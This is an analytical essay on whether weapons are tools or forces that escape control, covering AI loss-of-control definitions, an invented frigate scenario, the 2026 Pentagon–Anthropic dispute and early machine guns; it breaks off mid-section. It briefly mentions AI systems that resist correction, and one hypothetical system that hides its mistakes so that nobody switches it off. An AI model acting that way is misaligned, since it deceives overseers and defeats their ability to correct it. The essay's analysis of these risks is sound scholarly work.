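# Military technology as a tool and as a force that escapes control

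## The two framings and what it means to control a weapon

Military technology is the equipment that armed forces fight with: weapons, the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry them, and the sensors and computers that find targets and direct fire. People who write about it explain its effects in two ways. On one view, a weapon is a tool, and the deaths it causes result from the choices of the people who designed it, ordered its use and fired it. On the other view, weapons can escape the control of the people responsible for them. An army may be unable to stop what it has released, governments may end up in a war that none of them chose, and rival states may spend decades building arsenals that all of them would rather do without.

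The tool framing is the view that the choices of the people who build, order and use a weapon should explain its effects. The loss-of-control framing is the view that a weapon, or the process that produces and uses it, can come to work against what the people responsible for it want. Both are habits of explanation rather than theories with an inventor, and the same person can hold one about rifles and the other about nuclear arsenals. They do not flatly contradict each other, since a defender of the tool framing can admit that governments lose control of wars and still insist that somebody's choice lies behind every step.

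Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in war now include examples of both framings. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that during the war with Iran, US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when somebody found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had almost started a war between the two nuclear powers. The journalist Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, concluded that the worry in this case was people making decisions, with AI's help, that kill other people, rather than "superintelligent sovereign software" making decisions that endanger people.

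That is the tool framing applied to AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and began her career as an Air Force intelligence officer, put it more bluntly to Keating's outlet, saying that there were always bad intelligence officers and that a bad one never asked where the data came from. But she added that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it rests on. If a tool regularly makes its users more careless, their choices no longer fully explain their mistakes. The public also doesn't know how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the tool framing than as evidence for it.

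*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on whether wars other than those between great powers make AI more dangerous, uses the loss-of-control framing. It defines loss of control as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy and pursuing objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. It hypothesizes that war makes this more harmful, because people at war deploy systems in a hurry, give them riskier powers and are less able to notice when something goes wrong. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses and concedes that there is little direct evidence on how conflict affects the likelihood of such scenarios. Human decisions play a part in this account, as they do in Keating's, but the two differ in what happens after the decision to deploy.

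The worry that machines will escape their makers' control is much older than current AI. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means for people to control machines, begins with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Wiener described how a machine can learn to beat its builder at a game if it can know all the legal moves, has a clear criterion for scoring them, and can adjust its play to score higher. The machine can do this even though it owes all its abilities to its builder and has nothing like a human mind. Wiener linked the problem to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do the cleaning, cannot make it stop, chops it in half, and then has two brooms to deal with.

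The essay points out that this fable favors the designer's point of view. Later scholars asked who the designer was and whose interests the design served. They held that a technology could work exactly as its makers wished and still be out of control, in the sense that it failed the people it affected. The theorist Langdon Winner objected that no one can tell from a technology's social origins what it will go on to do. His objection is awkward for a simple tool framing, which tends to infer a technology's effects from its makers' intentions. The exchange also shows that people can easily argue about "control" without noticing that some mean control by the designer and others mean control by everyone.

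### Four claims under one name

In arguments about weapons, "loss of control" covers at least four claims, and each answers a different question.

- A device escapes its user. The question is whether the weapon does what the person operating it meant it to do.
- A war escapes governments. Here the question is whether any government chose the war it got, including when it began, how far it spread and when it stopped.
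- Competition escapes every state. Could any state stop developing a weapon without accepting a danger that it thinks worse?
- A system pursues goals of its own. What does the system's behaviour tend to bring about, across many situations, and did anyone intend that?

These claims can be true or false separately. Two states' missiles might all work perfectly while the states remain stuck in an arms race that both would like to leave. A gun might jam every day in a war that its government planned carefully and is winning. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others. Accident reports and weapons tests provide evidence about devices, diplomatic archives about wars, and the history of budgets and treaties about competition. Most of the evidence about systems with goals of their own comes from experiments on AI models, and a laboratory finding that a language model deceives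 is of very little use in explaining how governments end up in wars they didn't intend.

The first and fourth claims are the easiest to confuse, because in both a machine does something its user didn't want. They differ in what happens when people try to correct the machine. A torpedo with a faulty rudder keeps failing in the same way, so an engineer who understands the fault can fix it. A system that pursues a goal may find another route when someone blocks the first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this kind of case because recovering from a system that resists correction is a different and harder problem than recovering from one that is merely unpredictable.

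### What control is

None of the four claims can be judged without some idea of what control is. Writers on AI often skip that step, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. The definition is broad enough to cover both a thermostat's owner and a government. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise even though it gets one every morning. Winning a fair lottery does not count as control because the winner has not won it reliably.

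Armed forces often use "control" in a different sense. Chin and colleagues cite a military definition of control as a commander's authority over some of the activities of other organisations. A general whose troops obey every order but whose offensive fails has control in this sense, but not in the sense Chin and colleagues use. Their sense is more useful for testing the loss-of-control framing, which also concerns results.

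They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a state. A system can be a heating unit, a fleet of trucks or an army, and it often contains smaller entities with goals of their own. In their notation, a function f(g, s) takes a goal g and a system s, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. A navy controls a particular outcome g if it has any system s for which f(g, s) returns "yes". An entity can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the second is a step toward the first. For example, a navy can be sure of getting a convoy through without being sure of saving any given ship in it.

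An entity needs four things to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets a road closure on the way to the airport, refuses to change route, and so misses the flight and loses the holiday. A cabinet that cannot give up an unreachable war aim has the same problem. A deadlocked government may be unable to set a goal at all.

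The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last action. This resembles the strategist John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Any step can fail on its own. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft crashed after the crew lost control. A commander under surprise attack may see the situation well enough but freeze because there are too many options. An action can also be carried out well but in the wrong place. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, arguably worked as its designers intended, but in 1940 the German army went around it through Belgium.

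A system with a working loop also needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it will face, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues give the example of a missile defence battery that can shoot down any one missile but may be helpless against a thousand that arrive together, and they compare this with Iran's use of cheap Shahed drones to overwhelm air defences. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. In 2014 the Swiss air force had pilots and aircraft but worked only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

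Finally, control requires that the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. If a delivery driver steals a loaded truck, the company loses control of the truck even though the driver has full control of it and no machine has failed. A government loses control of its military in the same way during a coup.

Capacity trades off against alignment because a subordinate with more freedom can handle more surprises but also has more ways to depart from the plan, and strict rules limit both. Armies have always faced this trade-off with human officers, and much of the dispute over weapons that choose their own targets is about the same trade-off with machines.

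It makes little sense to ask whether "we" are in control, since the requirements come in degrees and attach to particular goals. Chin and colleagues insist on also asking who holds the control and at what level. For weapons, the level may be a single weapon, a military operation, a war, or the development of weapons among states. A failure at a lower level does not always cause a failure at a higher one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but it sank because the iceberg opened five.

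By this account's standard, as Chin and colleagues admit, people lose control whenever they miss a train. A term that covers both missed trains and nuclear war doesn't help anyone decide when to be alarmed. The account also leaves the meaning of "reliably" to context, which is a real gap when discussing war, where almost no government gets everything it set out to get. But the definition does make claims about control specific enough to check. Under it, "the weapon got out of control" has to mean that some named person or body had a goal and lost the ability to reach it.

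### Narrower definitions from AI safety

Most definitions of loss of control in the AI literature cover much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require systems that have capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do harm. The report distinguishes these scenarios from ordinary cases in which today's systems produce unwanted results. It concentrates on active loss of control, in which a system works to defeat oversight, and sets aside the passive kind, in which people depend on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct what happens.

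The definitions differ on whose control is lost. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is anyone's. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system, while *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* refers to operators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to humans in general losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of such definitions and found them too diverse to yield a common one. It reports the same lack of consensus in other safety-critical sectors.

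The choice between developer and operator matters a good deal for weapons. If the developer of an air-defence system can disable it from abroad, the developer keeps full control of it, but the army that bought it may discover in the middle of a war that it has none. Uuk and colleagues also separate control from alignment. A system is aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends. Alignment with the developer is sufficient for control in their sense but not necessary, since people might control a misaligned system with other safeguards.

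Chin and colleagues define loss of control more broadly, by whether people can still get what they care about rather than whether they can still constrain the AI. They point out that people can lose that ability through mere disruption, without the AI gaining control of anything. The false report about the Chinese ship was not a loss of control under the narrower definitions, because no AI system was operating outside anyone's control. Under the broader definition, US commanders came close to losing control of whether their country fought China.

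The narrow usage suits bodies that write about catastrophic AI risk, which need a term for the worst case that excludes failures like a shop's faulty chatbot. But a study of military technology can't adopt it wholesale. Runaway devices, wars and arms races don't require general-purpose AI, so the narrow usage would settle three of the four claims by definition. The broad definition works if the report also says, each time it's used, how bad the loss is and how hard it would be to reverse. According to Uuk and colleagues, the AI literature already grades such events by severity and persistence, from a mild and easily corrected "deviation" up to "strict" loss of control.

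### A warship on automatic

An invented case shows how people can have control of a weapon at one level but not at another. A frigate is escorting tankers through a strait during a limited war. Its radar detects sea-skimming missiles 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, which leaves about 83 seconds before impact. The officer in charge of missile defence needs 20 seconds to judge each contact and approve an interceptor. That is fast enough for two missiles, but six would take two minutes, and the ship would be hit before the officer finished. So the captain switches the system to automatic. The computer now fires at anything that fits the profile of an incoming missile, taking three seconds per target, while the officer watches, ready to stop it.

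The frigate now carries what the US military defines as an autonomous weapon, one that, once switched on, can pick out targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." This definition, from a Pentagon directive of January 2023, expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, 2023). A 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had been removed. Governments have not agreed on an international definition.

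Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an attack under way. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that Chin and colleagues describe, and the phrases indicate whether a person does the deciding. An article in Just Security roughly matches "human in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons and "human on the loop" to "operator-supervised" ones. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis from before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that US policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and never used that phrase.

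The rules provide for decisions like the captain's. An older Department of Defense text allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, if the weapons did not select people as targets. The 2023 version went a little further. According to Breaking Defense, it exempts supervised systems from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people.

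Nobody aboard chooses the interceptor missile's target, but the captain set the goal that nothing matching the profile should reach the ship, and uses the computer to achieve it, much as an office manager uses a thermostat. If the goal is to stop incoming missiles, the captain is in control as long as the profile is right. But the captain gave up control over whether the ship fires only at what an officer has looked at by turning the switch. The officer is formally on the loop, but with six engagements in 18 seconds, that may give the officer very little control. This is why many people want a stricter standard of meaningful human control, a disputed phrase for how much understanding, time and authority a person must have over an attack.

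At the level of the ship, however, the crew keeps control by giving up control of the missile. Automatic fire saves the frigate, which would have sunk if the crew had needed to approve each shot. The phrase "human in the loop" describes control at only one level, so anyone who treats it as the mark of control in general will misread this case.

In a different attack, 40 cheap drones approach the frigate, which carries 32 interceptors and uses one per drone. The computer works flawlessly and every interceptor hits, but the remaining eight drones strike the ship. No device has escaped its user. The captain has lost control of the ship because it carried too few interceptors, and the cause lies with whoever decided years earlier that 32 would be enough.

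In another version of the scenario, there are no drones, but a patrol aircraft from a neutral country descends quickly towards the frigate. The computer classes it as a missile and shoots it down. The neutral country then closes the port where the escort refuels, and the admiral, whose goal was to keep the strait open, has to withdraw. A sensing failure at the lowest level has ruined the higher-level operation without harming the ship.

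The war can go wrong even when everything below it goes right. Suppose the frigate shoots down all six missiles, the escort counterattacks and wins, and the opposing government, which cannot risk looking beaten, bombs a harbour on the other side's coast. Within a week the two countries are in a general war, although every weapon did what its user intended. A defender of the tool framing can correctly say that somebody ordered the bombing, but both governments wanted a limited war and neither could keep it limited.

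It matters that both governments failed, because a war has escaped governments only if none of them achieved what it set out to do. In war each side is the main disturbance the other must overcome, so one side's control normally comes at the other's expense. When one government loses control of a war in this ordinary way, the war hasn't escaped governments, since the winner got what it wanted. Chin and colleagues observe, however, that control isn't always zero-sum and that several entities can lose it at once.

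One more level involves both navies together. After the battle, the opposing navy buys enough drones to send sixty at a time. The frigate's navy doubles its magazines and removes the supervising officer, who was too slow to be useful. Each step is sensible given the one before, but after ten years both navies are poorer and less safe. It isn't obvious that anyone has lost control, because perhaps nobody ever had it. No entity could set a goal for both navies. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity as a whole as having no defined locus of authority and no deliberately designed loop. They note that some critics reject talk of losing control of AI because people cannot lose what they never had. They also give an example of successful control at this level. States detected the thinning of the ozone layer, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban, and the layer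 is gradually recovering.

The frigate's computer has no goals of its own in any of these versions. It shot down the patrol aircraft because it used too crude a profile, which an engineer can correct. The fourth claim would need a different case, such as a system that had come to favour staying on automatic and hid its mistakes from the officer so that nobody would switch it off. Chin and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier tools of war because it affects what people decide to do as well as what they can do.

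### What depends on the choice

The choice of framing most immediately affects who gets blamed. Under the tool framing, an inquiry into the Chinese ship would start with the analyst and then turn to the officers who sent up aircraft based on a single report. Under the loss-of-control framing, it would focus more on the people who gave analysts a system whose errors look just like its findings. Both framings can be abused. Commanders can use talk of runaway machines as an excuse, and a strict search for the responsible user tends to punish the last person who touched the equipment. In the case of the two navies and their drones, it is hard to see whom a court could charge.

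The framings also lead to different kinds of regulation. If users' choices explain a weapon's effects, regulation should rely mainly on training, rules of engagement and prosecutions. If the trouble lies in devices, design and testing matter more. If wars escape governments' control, enemies need reliable ways to communicate. If competition is the problem, rivals need binding agreements, since one navy's restraint may only expose its crews. Actual positions don't fit the framings neatly. The Pentagon's directive relies on senior officials to review new autonomous weapons before development goes ahead. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic want national laws and a new treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. Someone who thinks of weapons purely as tools could also support such a treaty, on the ground that some tools are too easy to misuse.

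The hardest disagreement is over whether better users would be enough. If everyone who handled the weapon were replaced by someone careful, well trained and well meaning, the scare over the Chinese ship would probably have been prevented. But the change wouldn't help a frigate that has 32 interceptors and faces 40 drones. A defender of the tool framing could fairly reply that the official who bought too few interceptors should be replaced too, and could say the same of many of the people above that official. This reply is weaker for competition between states, where each government is responding to the other and good judgement on one side doesn't remove the danger from the other. It is also weaker if a system pursues goals of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such a system might give false information or conceal what it is doing, in which case even a careful operator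 would be relying on false or incomplete information.

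## The argument that a weapon is only a tool

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of American opponents of gun control. *On Guns and other Devices*, a short essay on the philosophy of technology, treats it as an example of most people's belief that technology in general is neutral and merely serves our goals. People make the same four-step argument about bombers, drones and AI.

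1. A weapon has no aims of its own.
2. Every use of a weapon follows from human decisions.
3. The same weapon has different effects in different hands.
4. So the explanation for what a weapon does, and the blame for it, belong with people.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because the right explanation depends on the question. Suppose a man with a knife wounds two people in a bar, and an equally angry man with a rifle kills eleven in another bar. Anger explains why each man attacked, but not why the second attack was so much worse, since their weapons differed. A defender of the argument can reply that somebody sold the second man the rifle, but the sale made a difference only because a rifle can kill more people than a knife can.

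### Whether a weapon can hold values

The first step is related to a broader claim that philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, the view that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses have moral value. Heyndels wrote in 2023 that explicit defences of the thesis were hard to find, and named Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt used the gun slogan as the title of his 2014 article.

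In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller sets out Pitt's argument and then attacks it. Pitt reasons that if a manufactured object contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it. They can't, so he concludes that the object contains values only in a trivial sense, if at all. Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and a rifle can't endorse anything.

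The best-known case against this view comes from Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks, built the overpasses on the Long Island parkways unusually low. According to Winner, Moses did this to block buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute the history, and Miller uses the story without taking a side.

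Pitt replies that someone asked to find the value in a blueprint of one of these overpasses could point only to the number giving the overpass's height. The blueprint has other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and another a mere measurement. Pitt also asks whose values an object would hold. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player may see it as a step towards a professional career.

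Miller answers that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. The low bridges would have worked so well because few people noticed what they did, whereas an open ban would probably have met opposition. Pitt's definition of a value also nearly assumes his conclusion, since no material object could endorse anything. Miller instead proposes a test in which an object embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. Moses's bridges would fail this test if low bridges were just cheaper.

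A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it lets armies use laser rangefinders, which can also damage eyes. The negotiators evidently thought that a design could be objectionable in itself. Pitt could reply that they were judging the designers, but I doubt that who is right makes any difference to military control.

If Miller is right about the bridges, they are still an example of very successful control. On Miller's account, Moses wanted to keep certain people off a beach, and the bridges did so every day without anyone giving an order. The story therefore fits the tool framing rather well, because it explains an object's effects by its builder's intentions. It counts against the separate idea that only the latest user's intentions matter. Miller stresses that built objects outlast their builders, so later officials inherit effects they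 never chose, though they can rebuild a bridge if they are willing to pay for it.

Winner's essay also argues that an atomic bomb requires a centralised and rigid chain of command, whatever the politics of the state that owns it. This claim is harder to reconcile with the view that a weapon is only a tool. A democracy that wants the bomb has to give up some of the openness and sharing in decisions about its use. The owner may dislike this constraint, but it isn't yet a loss of control, since a government can avoid it by doing without the bomb. Whether its rivals leave it that choice is a question about competition between states, which is closer to the subject of Winner's earlier book *Autonomous Technology*.

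### Whether every use follows from a decision

The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both the slogan and its opposite. In Latour's account, a person and a gun together form a new actor, which may have a goal that neither had before. Someone who meant only to hurt an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun. *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022) builds its proposals for gun reform on Latour's line "You are different with a gun in your hand." The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, similarly argues that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman and the other person into a potential victim, so agency belongs to the person and gun together.

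Miller sympathizes with this view but doubts that it will persuade anyone whose experience is different. Miller carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service and felt like someone carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager, described feeling like a superhero. He knew that if he kept carrying it, he would sooner or later pull the trigger. These two memoirs suggest that the effect of carrying a gun depends on the setting as well as the gun, though they can't establish how often guns change people.

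Pitt can accept all of this. He holds that only people have motives, so for him Canada's story is about a boy whose motives changed, partly because of the gun. His disagreement with Latour is then largely about what to call an actor. The practical question is whether the boy could still get what he wanted. Canada could foresee what the gun would do to his judgement and could decide to stop carrying it, though in the middle of a fight he might have had far less control. Latour is right that a weapon can shape its user's choices, sometimes badly, but the user may still be able to stop carrying it.

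Autonomous weapons make the second step harder to defend. An essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, points out that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves, even if guns cannot. The step's claim that "every use follows from human decisions" might mean that some human decision came before every use, which is true of almost any weapon, including a landmine that kills a farmer thirty years after a soldier buried it. Or it might mean that somebody decided on each attack. That is true of an aimed rifle shot, but not of the landmine, or of the frigate in the previous section, whose captain switched the defences to automatic and left the computer to choose the targets.

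The weaker reading is often enough to assign blame, because people can be at fault for starting something without knowing how it will end. But it is a poor way to explain what happened. The soldier's decision explains why there was a mine in the field, but not why it killed the farmer rather than an enemy.

### The same weapon in different hands

The third step is a claim about history with a good deal of evidence behind it. Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer turned military historian, argued that technology by itself had hardly ever decided battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* traces this view to a study he did for the US Army in 1964. Weapons had become more lethal since antiquity, and much more so since the middle of the nineteenth century. Yet the average daily casualty rate in battle had fallen since 1600, with some exceptions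 in the nineteenth century. Dupuy attributed this fall to changes in the way soldiers fought.

Dupuy concluded that working out how to use a weapon mattered more than inventing it. In more than two thousand years of warfare, Dupuy found only six tactical systems in which weapons and tactics fitted together so well that armies won decisively with few losses. The earliest was Alexander the Great's and the latest was the German blitzkrieg of about 1940. Dupuy made one exception, for strategic nuclear weapons, which might have changed warfare by themselves.

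This evidence is weaker than it looks. A daily rate can fall while total deaths rise, if armies grow and battles last for months. Dupuy also seems to have judged the fit between weapons and tactics partly by its results, which would make it unsurprising that good fits produced victories. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of how armies use their forces, called the record of predictions based on such factors "poor". And if soldiers spread out and dug in because they would have died otherwise, the weapons forced them to adapt, though they did so intelligently.

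Aircraft carriers between the world wars make a better test, because the British, American and Japanese navies started with the same invention at about the same time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the carrier tonnage of all three. Britain began with a clear lead. The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, and in 1921 British airmen went to Japan to train its navy's flyers. By 1941, Japan and the United States both had stronger carrier forces than Britain.

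Much of the reversal came from how the two countries organised naval aviation. In 1918 Britain merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939. The air force cared more about bombers, and the navy had lost most of the officers who understood flying. The US Navy kept its aviators and in 1921 gave them their own bureau under Rear Admiral William Moffett. A few years later, Congress required carrier commanders to be trained airmen, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly.

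The Americans also found a better way to use the ships. War games at the Naval War College suggested that the number of aircraft a carrier could launch together mattered most. Captain Joseph Reeves, who took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, tested this on the experimental carrier *Langley*. His crews parked aircraft on the deck instead of sending each one below before the next could land, and the ship went from operating about 14 aircraft to about 40. British crews mostly kept theirs in the hangar. HMS *Illustrious*, which entered service in 1940, had room for 36 aircraft, about half as many as an American carrier of similar size.

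Japan's main innovation was to concentrate its carriers. In April 1941 its navy put them under a single command, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. Neither of the other navies had yet used carriers on that scale.

Not all of these differences were matters of choice. Britain expected to fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, within range of land-based bombers, so it had good reason to give *Illustrious* an armoured hangar, even though this left less room for aircraft. A small number of aircraft could still do great damage. In November 1940, 21 old-fashioned biplanes from *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. Once aircraft could carry heavy bombs and torpedoes over long distances, all three navies came to rely on carriers, even though many of their admirals had preferred battleships. Organisation strongly influenced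 who used carriers well and how soon, but it had much less influence on whether battleships would stay supreme.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and sound judgement more valuable. Companies can supply both because they work among stable institutions, with shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and some agreement about their goals. In war, the enemy hides and fakes data, and people on the same side disagree about the goal.

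Lindsay reviews eight conditions that favour automation by machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Only one of them, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war, and there is no such tolerance in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Another condition is that what the machine learns should not change quickly. AI could undermine this condition if it speeds up war, as people expect it to.

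An older case in Lindsay's article shows how much weapons can depend on the people who maintain them. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a largely automated shield against missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could make its software trustworthy, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions or know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

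In 2023 Lindsay could describe all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction. This is now too narrow, because newer models can plan and carry out long tasks. Lindsay's argument about institutions doesn't depend on that description, but the argument only partly supports the view that a weapon is only a tool. Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to become so complex that they are hard to manage, which no commander would choose. The "hands" in the third step are usually organisations, and no single person in an organisation decides how it will use a weapon.

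### Whose tool it is

If a weapon is only a tool, people are to blame for the harm it does, but the argument leaves open which people. A weapon's maker, its buyer and the commander who uses it may each want something different from it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over such a difference.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on February 26.

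In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. By "fully autonomous" he meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which is a narrower category than the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, since that also covers supervised ones.

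The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. The dispute was therefore over who had the right to rule these uses out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company." AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, objected to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

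In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

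By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took about two months longer than planned because so many systems contained the model, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report that cited the BBC. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted the technology chief of Palantir, a defence software company, as saying that the change had no operational impact. Palantir had an interest in saying this because it runs one of the platforms that had used Claude.

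Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

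Both the Pentagon and Anthropic could appeal to the idea that a weapon is only a tool. The Pentagon can say that a tool should serve the officials who answer to voters for its use, and that one that refuses an order in battle has failed. Anthropic can say that if people are to blame for what a weapon does, some of the blame may fall on a company that sells a product for a job it knows the product can't do. The idea can't settle their dispute, because it attributes a weapon's effects to human choices but provides no way to decide between people who disagree about those choices.

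Anthropic's doubts about reliability make the tool framing harder to defend. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight they can't be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops do. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, so its position was expensive, though a reputation for caution also has some commercial value. A defender of the tool framing can reply that people choose to put an unreliable weapon into service and deserve blame for doing so. Even people who see AI as a normal technology, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, can agree with that.

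But suppose that a commander sends out such a weapon and it misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and destroys it. The commander's decision explains why a machine was choosing targets, but investigators would have to study the machine to find out why it chose the bus. They would also study a rifle that went off by accident, but they could expect to find a worn part. With an AI model, even the engineers who trained it may not be able to say what went wrong or whether it will happen again.

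## The machine gun from Gatling to 1918

A machine gun is nearly as easy to understand as a rifle, and a trained crew can usually work out why one has stopped. Its effect on war was much harder to foresee. Richard Gatling, who invented an early one, said he expected it to shrink armies, while most European officers expected little from it. By 1916, machine guns were helping to kill men in numbers that no general staff had planned for. People who warn about AI weapons often cite the machine gun for this reason, so it matters whether anyone lost control and what they lost control of.

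### Two guns and their crews

Gatling, a North Carolinian who had settled in Indianapolis, patented his gun in November 1862. It had six barrels around an axle. *Manually Operated Machine Guns* (Chinn, 1951) describes an improved model that one man kept loaded while another aimed it and turned a crank. As the barrels went round, cartridges dropped in one at a time, and each barrel fired when it reached the same point in the circle. The gun stopped firing when the man stopped cranking. *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (Marcot, 1991) reprints an advertisement from about 1864 that promised up to 200 shots a minute, at a rate "entirely under the control of the operator." The gun needed five to eight men to work at full capacity.

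In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American electrical engineer working in London, replaced the crank with a mechanism that used the recoil from each shot to load the next. The barrel moved back about two centimetres, which unlocked the breech and set off a cycle that ejected the empty case and drew a new cartridge from a canvas belt. A spring then pushed the parts forward again. The gun fired about 600 shots a minute for as long as the gunner pressed the trigger and the belt lasted.

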